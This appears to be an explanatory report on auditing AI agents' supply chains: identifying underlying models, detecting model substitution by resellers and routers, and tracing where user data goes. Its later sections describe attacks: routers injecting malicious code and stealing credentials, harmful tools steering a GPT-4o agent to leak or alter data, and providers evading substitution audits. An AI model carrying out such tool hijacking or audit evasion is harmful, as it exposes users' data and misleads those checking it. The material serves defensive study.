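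The discovery depended largely on luck, since derivation normally leaves no trace in traffic. Cursor's developers had put the original model's name into their own model's identifier, which passed through users' computers. Without that name in the identifier, the same proxy would not have revealed the connection. VentureBeat adds that the previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked this kind of interception, and that Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The identifier was only a label, so Cursor's confirmation was still needed to establish that its model was derived from the original.

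Cases like this come to light only when a vendor accidentally reveals its base model and someone notices, so they are a poor guide to how often vendors leave a base model unnamed. That no such case is known for a vendor is very weak evidence that it built its model from scratch.

### Reading the vendor's documents

Without the vendor's help, documents are often the best evidence available about a remote tool. A technical reference may not name a model, but an option to produce a written summary, or a higher price for more accurate results, suggests that the tool uses one.

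The vendor's list of subprocessors can help identify the company that runs the model. A *subprocessor* is a company that handles personal data on behalf of a supplier. If the parser's vendor sends contracts containing people's names to a model provider, that provider is normally a subprocessor. Many vendors publish their lists, partly because they have a legal duty to tell customers who handles their data. A typical entry gives the company's name, location and purpose. An operator can therefore learn the name of a provider that its own network monitoring could not find.

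Such a list is much less informative about models, as Cursor's supply chain shows. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others. If Fireworks processed requests containing personal data, it would belong on Cursor's list of subprocessors. Moonshot would not belong there just for having created the base model, because others can run an open model without sending Moonshot any data. A customer who found Fireworks on the list would know which company might see its code, but would have no particular reason to suspect that the model came from Kimi, since Fireworks could be hosting almost any open model.

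Lists also tend to cover a vendor's whole business. If the translator's vendor lists OpenAI, the translator may use an OpenAI model, or the vendor may use one only to answer support emails. An entry doesn't usually show whether a company handles every request or is a rarely used fallback. A model provider that receives no personal data may be missing. If the vendor lists only its router, the operator has to look for the router's own list to find the next companies in the chain. Vendors revise their lists, so a dated copy of each is worth saving.

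### Questioning the vendor

Some facts are available only from the vendor. A general question about whether it uses AI will probably get a general answer, so it is better to ask about one tool at a time:

- Which models can this tool call, in which exact versions, and what triggers each call?
- Which company runs each model, and can a router or a fallback change the choice?
- Do you store the model name that comes back with each response, and for how long?
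- If you trained the model yourselves, which model did you start from?
- How much notice will you give before any of this changes?

A truthful answer to the question about the starting model would have revealed Kimi. The operator should label the vendor's answers as declared, date them, and compare them with the other evidence. If a vendor says it uses only its own models but lists a model provider as a subprocessor, the operator should ask for an explanation, which may be innocent.

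A vendor may refuse to answer, or may answer honestly and still be wrong. For example, the translator's vendor might list the models its router is supposed to choose from without knowing that the router company added another last week. If a vendor refuses, the entry stays unknown and the operator has to decide whether it can accept that.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

Vendors may know even less about how other companies made the models they use. Developers now routinely use existing models to write training examples for a new one, filter its data or judge its answers. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) presents ModSleuth, a system that uses Anthropic's agent Claude Code to help trace these connections through public documents.

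ModSleuth gathers a model's official papers, web pages and code, and extracts every mention of another model or dataset. It then works out which release each mention refers to. This is often difficult, because a paper may give only a family name while the code specifies an exact version. When the evidence doesn't settle the version, ModSleuth records only the family. It adds a link to its graph only if a passage in a source supports that link. It then repeats the search for each model or dataset it has found.

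The researchers distinguish two kinds of dependency. A *direct dependency* affects the final model's training or weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Examples include the data used to train a filter and a model that wrote some of the training data. An *indirect dependency* influences the developers' decisions without entering the training, as when they use another model to evaluate their drafts. Models that appear in a paper only for comparison don't count. A direct dependency can be many steps away in ModSleuth's graphs, whereas in package graphs it is always one step away.

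Adhikesaven and colleagues tested ModSleuth on four model releases with unusually thorough documentation. It found 1,060 dependencies that passed a check against the sources, compared with 314 for the best of four general-purpose AI systems given the same task. A broader count, which includes dependencies found while investigating related models, came to 1,654, of which 1,191 were direct. Only 28 of the direct dependencies involved making one model from another's weights, as Cursor did with Kimi, while 350 involved operations on training data, such as generating or filtering it. A vendor that names its base model may therefore have left out most of the other models that contributed to its own.

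One of the four was DR Tulu, a model for research tasks from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The main text of its paper attributes the training data to OpenAI models. An appendix also mentions data from another Ai2 system, ScholarQA, whose code uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. ModSleuth identified Claude as a dependency of DR Tulu. The default setting is good evidence of which model ran, but developers can change it, so an operator should label this link as inferred.

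Ai2's Olmo 3 had the longest chains, with up to eight steps. About three quarters of its verified dependencies came from outside Ai2. During part of the training, Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged responses to prompts whose answers no program could check. The Olmo 3 versions called RL-Zero also depend on Qwen2.5-Coder because Ai2 had used it to rework code data at an earlier stage, but the documentation pages for those versions don't mention Qwen2.5-Coder. According to Adhikesaven and colleagues, even the original developers hadn't known about some of the dependencies found in the four releases.

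ModSleuth can find only what someone has published, so its counts are minimums, and a secretive developer's model may appear to have no ancestors. Another Claude model checked the 1,060 links, so the search and the check could share mistakes. The method also needs a model's name to start from, so it can't trace the parser's vision model until someone identifies it. Its results are more useful for assessing licences and inherited faults than for assessing confidentiality.

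### The contract agent after the search

Suppose the operator has completed all five steps. The parser's vendor will not name its vision model, but its subprocessor list includes one model provider for document processing. In its documents, the search vendor names a family of models for summaries and describes ranking pages by meaning, which suggests a second model. Its subprocessor list includes only one model provider. The translator's vendor has named its router and the three models it can choose from, but keeps no record of which model handled each request.

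| Dependency | Which model? | Which provider? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store: embedding model | Observed | Observed | Code and traffic |
| Document parser: vision model | Unknown | Declared | Subprocessor list |
| Web search: summarising model | Declared, family only | Declared | Technical documents and subprocessor list |
| Web search: ranking model | Existence inferred, name unknown | Inferred to be the same provider | Description of the ranking, and only one provider on the list |
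| Translator: router | Not applicable | Declared (router company) | Vendor's answer |
| Translator: three candidate models | Declared | Inferred to be each model's developer | Vendor's answer |
| Translator: model used for a particular clause | Unknown | Unknown | Vendor keeps no record |

The operator has observed one of the seven models, and vendors have declared four. The operator has inferred that the ranking model exists, and the vision model's identity is still unknown. The operator has only inferred the providers of the translator's models, because a router can send a request for an open model to any company that hosts it.

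The operator also can't be sure there are only seven models. The router might use a model of its own to rate each request, as OpenRouter's automatic router does, and the translator's vendor might not think to mention it. Each remote tool should therefore have one more entry, labelled "unknown", for models that nobody has mentioned.

Some gaps are easy to close. One email to the search vendor could establish who runs the ranking model, and the translator's vendor could start saving the model names its router returns. The vision model is the most urgent gap, because it reads every scanned page the agent reviews. If the vendor still refuses to name it, the operator can look for a parser that runs on its own machines, where an engineer can read the code and monitor its network traffic.

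## Checking that the named model is the one that answers

Even if the vendor of the contract agent's translator starts saving the model names that its router returns, those names won't prove which model answered, because the router company's software can return any name. *Model substitution* means answering with a different model from the one named to the customer. A provider might do this to save money or because the named model is overloaded.

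Asking a model to identify itself is not a reliable check. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked several open models what they were. At best, the models gave their family and developer. They were right less than 5% of the time when asked for details such as their size. Telling them to claim to be Meta's Llama usually changed the family name they gave.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

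Cai and colleagues treat the problem as a statistical test. An *endpoint* is an address that answers model requests. The auditor sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted *reference* copy of the named model, then checks whether both sets of answers could have come from the same model. If the model is open, the auditor can run the reference on its own machines. For a closed model, the developer's official service can be the reference for testing resellers, but outsiders have no reference for testing the official service itself.

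The comparison has to be statistical because models choose their words partly at random. Cai and colleagues found that even with the randomness switched off, answers from commercial services never exactly matched those from their own copies of two open models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

Many audits use the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. For example, an auditor might ask a model to schedule a meeting and offer it three calendar tools that would all work, sending this prompt 50 times to the reference and 50 times to the endpoint.

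| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Endpoint | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. Score each pair of answers for similarity. Here, a pair scores 1 if both answers chose the same tool and 0 if they didn't.
2. Find the average score within each set. It is 0.46 for the reference (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) and 0.34 for the endpoint.
3. Find the average score for pairs with one answer from each set, which is 0.33.
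4. Add the two averages from within the sets and subtract twice the average across them: 0.46 + 0.34 − 0.66 = 0.14.

The result is the squared MMD, which would be zero if each tool had appeared equally often in both sets. For written answers, the auditor needs a different similarity score, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same word or character.

Two batches of answers from one model also differ a little by chance, so the auditor uses a *permutation test* to check whether 0.14 is unusually large. The auditor pools all 100 answers, splits them at random into two groups of 50 and calculates the squared MMD again. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the difference tends to be by chance. In this example, the values from the random splits average about 0.026, and only about 5 in 1,000 reach 0.14. Auditors usually raise an alarm if fewer than 5% of these values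 are as large as the real one, so this endpoint fails.

With that threshold, an endpoint that exactly matches the reference still fails about one test in 20. A failed test shows only that the answers differ, which may be because of another model, a different setting or an extra instruction.

### Similar substitutes and occasional ones

Tests like this easily separate unrelated models. Cai and colleagues tried harder cases, including *quantised* models, which store their weights with less precision so that they cost less to run. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantised version, but the classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing. They also tried Model Equality Testing (MET), an MMD test on text that Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced in 2024. When a quantised version supplied 20% of a large model's answers, MET raised an alarm in only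 about 5% of trials, the same as its false alarm rate.

Later methods are better at detecting partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for differences between honest providers, which choose their own settings and add their own instructions. Once adjusted to tolerate those differences, neither MET nor a second text-based test could detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests. API-TAIL measures how surprising each answer would be if the named model had written it, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still very surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, but in one setting it never detected a 10% substitution by an older release of the same model. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 endpoints that seemed honest from their documentation and a short check. It needs the named model's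 weights, so it works only for open models.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that needs only text. It asks for random numbers or strings, because each model produces its own patterns when asked for random output. For pairs of models that it could tell apart well enough, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time, with 1.7% false alarms.

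### What two audits of resellers found

A *shadow API* is an unofficial reseller of model access that doesn't document its source. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, March 2026) identified 17 in the code behind 187 research papers. In late 2025 the researchers tested eight models at each of three popular services, using LLMmap, a program that recognises a model from its answers to a fixed set of queries. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (46%) failed the test.

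In a test on models whose identity the researchers knew, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest endpoints. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one failure, so test errors probably don't explain all 11. Of the 11 failed endpoints, only four matched a model from a different developer, including two sold as GPT-5 that resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The other seven matched a relative of the named model. Four of those relatives were larger or newer than the named model, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting and may partly reflect mistakes in telling close relatives apart.

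A service could also pass the check and still give worse answers. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers may have limited the model's reasoning to save money.

*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) covers 20 *relays*, routers that resell access to named models. For each of two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared each relay's accuracy with the official service's.

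They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price, and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is suggestive but not established. Some shortfalls were very large. One relay's Opus 5 got 41% of questions right, while the official model got them all right.

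Wu and colleagues also mixed official answers with those of cheaper models to see what their test would miss. It flagged every simulation in which Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied a quarter of the answers. When GPT-6 Luna, a relative of Astra, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers, the test flagged only 4% of simulations, rising to 78% when Luna replaced half. A relay that passes the test may therefore still be taking many of its answers from a related model.

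Neither study used a random sample of the market, so their failure rates don't show how common substitution is. The rates are even less informative about the endpoints behind agents' tools, since a vendor that contracts directly with a model provider is in a very different position from a customer of an anonymous reseller.

### AgentProv

Providers often add a *system prompt*, a standing instruction placed before the customer's request. This changes the model's wording, and a test based on text can mistake that change for a substituted model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead tests which tool a model chooses. Each of its 20 prompts describes an everyday task and offers several tools that would do it equally well, as in the calendar example. The tools are shuffled and given descriptions of similar length, so that any preference comes from the model. AgentProv sends each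 prompt 50 times, adds up the differences across the 20 prompts and applies a permutation test. The 1,000 requests usually cost less than a dollar.

The researchers compared 36 open models in pairs, and AgentProv told all 630 pairs apart. It raised no false alarms when they compared each model with itself. Two text-based tests, MET and a rank-based test called RUT, also caught all 630 substitutions, so AgentProv's advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms. To measure these, the researchers added three different system prompts to five models and changed nothing else. AgentProv raised one false alarm in 15 tests (7%), compared with ten for MET and eight for RUT. MET raised a false alarm for three of the five models even when the system prompt was a single space.

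One false alarm in 15 is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 32% if the tests are treated as independent. In a separate experiment, AgentProv wrongly flagged two of six models after the researchers added instructions from an agent framework. Tool vendors may well use similar instructions, so operators could see a false alarm rate closer to this higher one. The 36 models were also small, although AgentProv separated all 36 pairs of nine larger OpenAI models too.

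### How many alarms are right

When substitution is rare, most of a test's alarms can be false even if the test catches every substitute. Suppose 5% of 1,000 endpoints use a substitute model, and the test flags all of them but also flags 7% of the endpoints that serve the named model. It then raises 50 correct alarms and about 67 false ones, so only about 43% of its alarms are correct.

| Endpoints with a substitute | False alarm rate | Correct alarms per 1,000 endpoints | False alarms per 1,000 endpoints | Share of alarms that are right |
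|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% (AgentProv with added system prompts) | 50 | 67 | 43% |
| 5% | 67% (MET with added system prompts) | 50 | 633 | 7% |
| 46% (failure rate in the shadow API audit) | 7% | 460 | 38 | 92% |
| 5% | 7% in each of two independent tests | 50 | 5 | 91% |

The 5% is an assumption, and the third row shows how much the result depends on it. An alarm is probably correct for an anonymous discount reseller but may well be false for a well-documented provider.

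A second test can remove most of the false alarms, as the last row shows, but only if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If a system prompt caused the alarm, running AgentProv again won't help because the prompt will still be there, so a different kind of test is more useful. *KBF* (2026) compares models' knowledge near its limits. In its own evaluation, it caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of an endpoint with itself. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about 67 cents. A second test can also miss real substitutions. If it catches 80% of them, an auditor who acts only when an endpoint fails both tests will miss ten of the 50.

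Another simple check can help explain an alarm. Most endpoints report how many *tokens*, or pieces of words, they received, and an auditor who knows how the model splits text can compare that number with the tokens actually sent. A constant surplus in the reported count suggests a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues found a surplus at five of nine endpoints on OpenRouter. MET flagged all five, while AgentProv flagged only the one with the largest surplus. This is consistent with hidden prompts setting off MET, but nobody outside the providers knows which models were running. Token reports can also be wrong. Five of the relays in the November study reported thousands more tokens than the official service did for the same request, and Wu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the cause was hidden text or different accounting.

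### Testing a model through a tool

These tests require the auditor to write the model's prompt and read its answer. The contract agent's operator can't do that with the parser's vision model. The operator sends page images, and the vendor's code writes the prompt and may edit the model's answer before returning it. AgentProv won't work here either, because the operator can't offer the vision model a choice of tools.

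A model can sometimes be identified through other software. In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents small programming tasks and recorded how the agents checked their work and recovered from errors. From that behaviour, they identified with 91% to 99% accuracy which of 24 models was in use. However, they ran the agent software themselves and needed separate reference recordings for each of the three agent programs they tested. When the test included models with no reference recordings, balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, fell to about 80%. To identify the parser's model this way, the operator would need recordings of the vendor's software running each candidate model, and only the vendor could make them.

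The vendor is usually better placed to do the audit. The translator's vendor can send test prompts to its router, and the operator can ask for the results, including the date, the reference and the number of requests. The operator can also send a fixed set of pages to the parser every month and compare the results with earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not which model the parser originally used.

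The memory store is easier to check because its server runs on the operator's machines and the operator can send its own requests to the provider. An embedding model returns almost the same numbers each time it receives the same text, so if the model is open, an engineer can run a copy and compare its numbers with the provider's.

### Changing routes and recognised audits

A test result describes an endpoint only at the time of the test. Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements after 11 to 18 days, and seven of 35 combinations of relay and model gained or lost a flag. Some of those had been close to the threshold, but Astra on one relay went from matching the official model to scoring 25 percentage points lower. When asked the same question about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes said the prize had not been awarded yet. The relay may have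 started sending some requests to an older model.

Endpoints that serve the model they name also vary over time. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (Zhu and Zhang, 2026) found that the same request to the same model name gave unstable results on shared services. When Zhu and Zhang ran a model on their own server, heavy traffic alone increased disagreement between its answers more than eightfold. An auditor should therefore collect fresh reference answers for each round and compare them with each other to see how much they vary.

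Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating a small set of test queries every day or every few thousand requests. But with a 5% false alarm rate, a daily test would flag an endpoint that serves the named model about three times in two months. It makes sense to respond to a single alarm with a larger test, and to contact the provider only if that test also fails.

A dishonest provider could also try to evade the audit by sending familiar test prompts to the real model and everything else to a cheaper one, or by training the cheaper model to imitate the real one's answers. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) demonstrates such imitation against existing tests. The AgentProv researchers tested their own method against imitation by training a small model to copy the tool choices of a larger model from the same family. The copy passed on the prompts used in its training but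 failed on 12 new ones.

New, private prompts therefore offer some protection, but they don't hide the pattern of an audit. A provider can easily notice fifty copies of one scheduling request, so an auditor should spread them among ordinary requests and use an ordinary customer's account. A provider can also avoid detection by substituting less often. AgentProv no longer detected GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o once GPT-4o answered half the requests. For a similar pair of GPT-5.4 models, it no longer detected the substitution once the named model answered 40%.

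### Attested hardware

Some processors can produce direct evidence of what they are running. They have a protected area, called an *enclave* or trusted execution environment, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. When software loads into the enclave, the processor calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if any part of the software changes. It then signs a statement containing the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The Brown University group's proposal for remote tools relies on this process, called remote attestation.

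The customer's software checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. It also sends a fresh random number for the processor to include in the statement, so the provider can't reuse an old one. The statement must also identify the encrypted connection, or the provider could show a genuine statement from one machine and answer from another.

A valid attestation statement proves that genuine hardware loaded particular software. To prove which model answers, the hash must cover the model's weights, and the customer must know the correct hash. Anyone can calculate it for an open model, but the developer of a closed model has to publish it. Attestation doesn't prove that the software behaves well, so somebody still has to inspect the code and confirm that it produces the published hash. The customer also has to trust the manufacturer, and physical attacks can sometimes extract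 information from an enclave.

In tests, this protection slowed the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. With 64 requests at once, the first word arrived 16% later and total output fell by 3%. With one request at a time, the first word arrived 9% later and output fell by 15%. The slowdown could differ for a large model spread across many processors. Cai and colleagues consider adoption the main obstacle, because providers need suitable hardware and must choose to offer attestation.

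Alternatively, the provider can supply evidence that it ran the promised calculation, an approach called *verifiable computation*. *IMMACULATE* (2026) applies this to a random sample of requests. In its tests, checking one request exposed a different model more than 40% of the time, but a quantised version of the promised model as little as 1.3% of the time. At that lower rate, a 95% chance of catching a provider that used the quantised version for every request would require about 230 checks.

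Attestation covers only the machine that provides it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEGIS, an attested router whose operator can't read or change the requests passing through it. Its trusted part is 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. If the translator's router worked this way, the vendor could verify that the router forwarded each clause unchanged to an approved address. The provider at that address could still answer with a different model unless it used attested hardware too. The contract agent's operator would also need evidence from the vendor, because the vendor's server is the one that connects to the router and checks its attestation.

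## Tracing which providers receive the user's data

Even a provider that runs exactly the model it names receives the user's text and may keep a copy. An operator can find out which providers hold which data by following one piece of text through the agent. For example, the scanned contract might have a German clause that names the supplier and caps its liability at €200,000.

### The path of one clause

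The operator holds the first copies, because the agent's software stores the scan and logs every tool call with its result. The operator decides who can read that log and when to delete it. The software also sends each tool result to the agent's own model, so that model's provider receives the clause as soon as the parser has read it.

The parser's vendor and the vision model's provider both receive the whole page, including any signatures and prices on it. The extracted text comes back through the vendor's server, so both companies can log the text as well as the image.

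The agent's model then calls the translator, and it may send the whole contract when one clause would be enough. The translator's vendor puts the text in its own prompt, perhaps with a glossary, and sends the prompt to the router.

The router checks the vendor's credential, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider and forwards the request under that account, as Xie and colleagues describe. The provider therefore sees the router company as its customer and may never learn which vendor or operator the clause came from. If the supplier asks for every copy to be deleted, the deletion request has to pass through the same companies in turn, and each needs a record that links the request to the right text.

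The web search may receive less, but a query about whether a €200,000 cap is normal reveals the amount without quoting the clause. The memory store sends text to the embedding model's provider. The memory store's vendor should receive nothing, because the server runs on the operator's machines.

One review can therefore send all or part of the clause to eight companies through its tools: two for the parser, three for the translator, two for the search and one for the memory store. The total rises to ten if you count all three of the router's possible providers.

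The user is unlikely to know which providers receive their data. Model Context Protocol requires the agent's software to get explicit consent before it exposes a user's data to a tool server, but the software can only ask about companies it can identify. The protocol's July 2026 version could help by standardising the fields of a *trace*, a linked record of the steps in one request, so that a trace can continue from the agent into the tool server and whatever the server calls (Model Context Protocol (2026)). The operator would still see the vendor's steps only if the vendor passed the trace on and shared its part of the record.

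### How long the text may stay

The large model providers have similar standard terms for businesses that send requests from their own software. OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in logs that it uses to detect abuse, and doesn't train on them unless the customer opts in. Anthropic deletes them within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*, but may keep them for two years if its safety systems flag them. It trains on stored data only with the customer's permission.

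How a vendor sends the text also affects how long the provider keeps it. If the parser's vendor uploads the page to OpenAI as a stored file instead of including it in the request, the file can stay there until the vendor deletes it.

Free services can have very different terms. An April 2025 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* let Google use text from unpaid accounts to improve its products and machine learning, and let human reviewers read it. A small tool vendor that relied on a free allowance would send its customers' contracts to the provider under terms like these.

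Some customers can get *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't store prompts or answers after it has responded. The tool vendor has to arrange this because it holds the account. The provider may still store some data, mostly when it suspects abuse or has a legal duty to keep it. Since June 2026, Anthropic has also required data from its most capable models to be stored for 30 days, on every platform that offers them, because some kinds of misuse are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot read this data by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

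OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which an automated system looks for misuse across requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure. OpenAI receives only a signal about the type of risk. But it reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice.

A vendor can therefore go from zero retention to 30 days by moving its tool to a newer model. The vendor would know about the change, because Anthropic rejects requests to these models until the customer turns storage on, but the operator would have to rely on the vendor to mention it.

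An operator's own zero-retention agreement doesn't cover its tools either. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave data sent to third-party tools to the policies of the companies that run them. Anthropic's connector for MCP servers is also outside zero retention, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, but the company doesn't block customers with such an agreement from using it. An operator could therefore lose the protection for data sent through the connector without seeing an error message.

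Routers add another set of terms. OpenRouter doesn't normally store prompts or answers unless the customer opts in, though it always stores details such as their length. It offers customers a 1% discount if they let it use their text to improve its product, so a translation vendor could get the discount by sharing its customers' contracts. The providers behind the router have their own policies. A customer can restrict requests to providers with zero retention, but OpenRouter doesn't count temporary copies in a provider's memory as retention.

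### What 428 routers did with the traffic

These are the published promises of well-known companies. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined routers from much less reputable sources. They bought access to 28 through the marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Each router has to decrypt requests before forwarding them, so it can read everything in them, including prompts, tool calls and credentials. No model provider offers customers a cryptographic check that an answer arrived unchanged.

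Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into their responses. Two used techniques to avoid detection. To detect credential theft, the researchers sent decoy credentials that they owned. Seventeen routers triggered decoys for Amazon's cloud service, and one took cryptocurrency with a decoy key. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, count these as 18 routers that abused credentials. About 2% of the routers tampered with responses and about 4% abused credentials.

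An honest router can also become dangerous if its owner secures it badly or buys capacity from someone whose router is badly secured. Liu and colleagues set up weakly protected decoy routers, and strangers used them to process 2 billion billed tokens. The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 sessions, the agent was running without a person approving each action, so a tampered response could have led directly to a harmful action.

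The rates don't carry over to the contract agent's translator. Most of the routers were free, and only one of the 28 paid routers inserted code, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.1% to 18% for paid routers. The study may also have missed the behaviour that matters most for a confidential contract. Decoy credentials reveal theft only when the thief uses them, so the study would not have detected a router that quietly copied and sold contracts.

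Wu and colleagues did not confirm any inserted content in 3,332 responses from the 20 relays they tested. Their requests were separate, harmless questions without credentials, so they may not have triggered the behaviour that Liu and colleagues found, and the two sets of results can't be pooled. Four relays returned tool calls even though the request told the model not to use tools. Wu and colleagues point out that a relay can store conversations while answering correctly, which no test of its answers can detect.

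### The chance of a breach

Even honest companies can lose data. Suppose each company has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, independently of the others (a figure assumed to make the arithmetic easy). The chance that none of *n* companies has a breach is 0.98ⁿ, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. An operator who knows only its four tool vendors would calculate 8%, but the figure for all 11 companies is 20%, or 18% without the memory store's vendor, which receives no text.

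The independence assumption leaves out shared causes. Several of the companies may use the same cloud host or the same software, such as the LiteLLM package, which attackers compromised in March 2026. In the table, each company's yearly risk stays at about 2%, and only the portion that comes from a cause affecting every company at once changes.

| Companies | Source of the risk | At least one breach | All breached in the same year |
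|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | All separate | 7.8% | Practically zero |
| 11 | All separate | 19.9% | Practically zero |
| 11 | Half shared, half separate | 11.4% | 1% |
| 11 | All shared | 2% | 2% |

Assuming that breaches are independent therefore overstates the chance of at least one breach and understates the chance of a very large one. The first breach causes most of the harm to the secrecy of a single clause. A joint breach is worse for the operator, because an attacker could combine the scanned pages with the searches and earlier contracts.

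The calculation also ignores how long each company keeps the text. If a breach exposes only what a company holds that day, a clause deleted after 30 days has about a 0.16% chance of exposure. For 11 such companies with independent risks, the combined chance is 1.8%. For a single company that keeps the clause for five years, it is 9.6%. One forgotten copy in a vendor's logs can be a bigger risk than ten copies deleted within a month. Short storage does less to protect the agent's work as a whole, because each company always holds the last month of contracts from an agent in daily use.

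### When one tool receives another tool's data

So far, each tool has received only the data for its own job. But the agent's model receives every tool's results, so it can include text from the parser in a call to any other tool.

In *Les Dissonances*, Li, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a harmful tool could exploit this. They took 66 real tools from the agent frameworks LangChain and LlamaIndex. For each one, their test program, Chord, created a harmful tool and gave both to an agent running GPT-4o. Chord then set the agent tasks that needed the real tool, with five rounds for each type of attack. They counted a tool as vulnerable if an attack worked in at least one round.

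With 50 of the 66 tools, the agent could be led to run the harmful companion as part of the task. The companion obtained data connected with the real tool in 48 cases and altered the real tool's input or results in 45. The data included home addresses, medical searches and the contents of documents. In one run, the companion changed a request for Netflix's share price to a request for Nike's.

The 66 tools were the ones, out of 281, that Li and colleagues could set up without paid accounts, so they aren't a random sample. The test also assumes that a harmful tool is already on the agent's list, and the study doesn't measure how often that happens. For an operator with four well-chosen tools, the study is mainly a reason to be careful about adding a fifth, especially as part of a bundle.

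Li and colleagues tried a defence called AirGap, which strips a tool's arguments of data it doesn't seem to need, on ten of the vulnerable tools. It didn't clearly help. When the harmful tool ran before the real one, it obtained data in 55% of attempts with the defence and 49% without. When it ran afterwards, the rates were 44% and 46%. This kind of filter depends on judging what a tool needs, and the harmful tools requested data that seemed to fit the task.

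*Information-flow control* avoids that judgement by labelling data by source and limiting where data with each label may go. The operator could allow contract text to reach the parser and translator but no other remote tool. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of research on agents and privacy, says that leaks from combining data across a session are among the risks that existing research covers least. Information-flow control was the only method in the survey that addressed both these leaks and inferences drawn over a session.

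### Sending less

Agents also send non-malicious tools more personal data than the tools need. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks, such as checking the weather near a doctor's office, and marked in advance which personal details each tool needed. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls included at least one unnecessary detail. Explicit instructions to protect privacy lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama-3.3-70B. These models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond better.

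Li and Xu's program, also called ToolMinimize, sits between the agent and its tools and rewrites each call before it leaves. First it searches the arguments for sensitive details and scores them:

privacy cost = sum over all details of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure is 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device, 0.8 for an outside company with a data agreement and 1 for an outside company without one. Necessity is 0 if the tool needs the information and 1 if it doesn't. Suppose an agent sends the full name and address of a cancer hospital in New York to a weather service that has no data agreement. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each, for a total of 10. The program then shortens the location to "New York, NY", which is all the service needs, and the total falls to 0. For other arguments, the program can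 delete an optional field, substitute a made-up value or shorten a number such as a map coordinate.

ToolMinimize reduced the privacy cost by 81% to 92% on 307 tool calls written by three models. Every rewritten call still had valid arguments, but that doesn't guarantee a useful result. When Li and Xu ran 20 complete tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four did not, because they needed map directions and ToolMinimize had removed the address.

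The reductions count only the details that the program detected. Its basic version found 44% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a name-recognition program raised this to 74%. In a test, it unnecessarily altered two of 20 harmless tasks.

The score also doesn't account for undisclosed providers, because it bases exposure on the company that hosts the tool. A translator under a data agreement scores 0.8 whether it runs its own model or sends the text through a router to three providers. An optional extension that removes more details has a similar problem. It asks GPT-4o whether each detail is essential, which sends the sensitive text to another model provider unless the operator uses a local model.

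### What the operator can do

| Choice | Effect on the clause | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the text | Tools receive it without names or other details | Missed details, and errors where the tool needed what was removed |
| Restrict a tool's arguments | The tool receives one clause instead of a contract | Blocked tasks, and rules to maintain for each tool |
| Limit onward transfer by contract | Fewer companies may receive or keep it | Negotiation, fewer available models and little means of checking |
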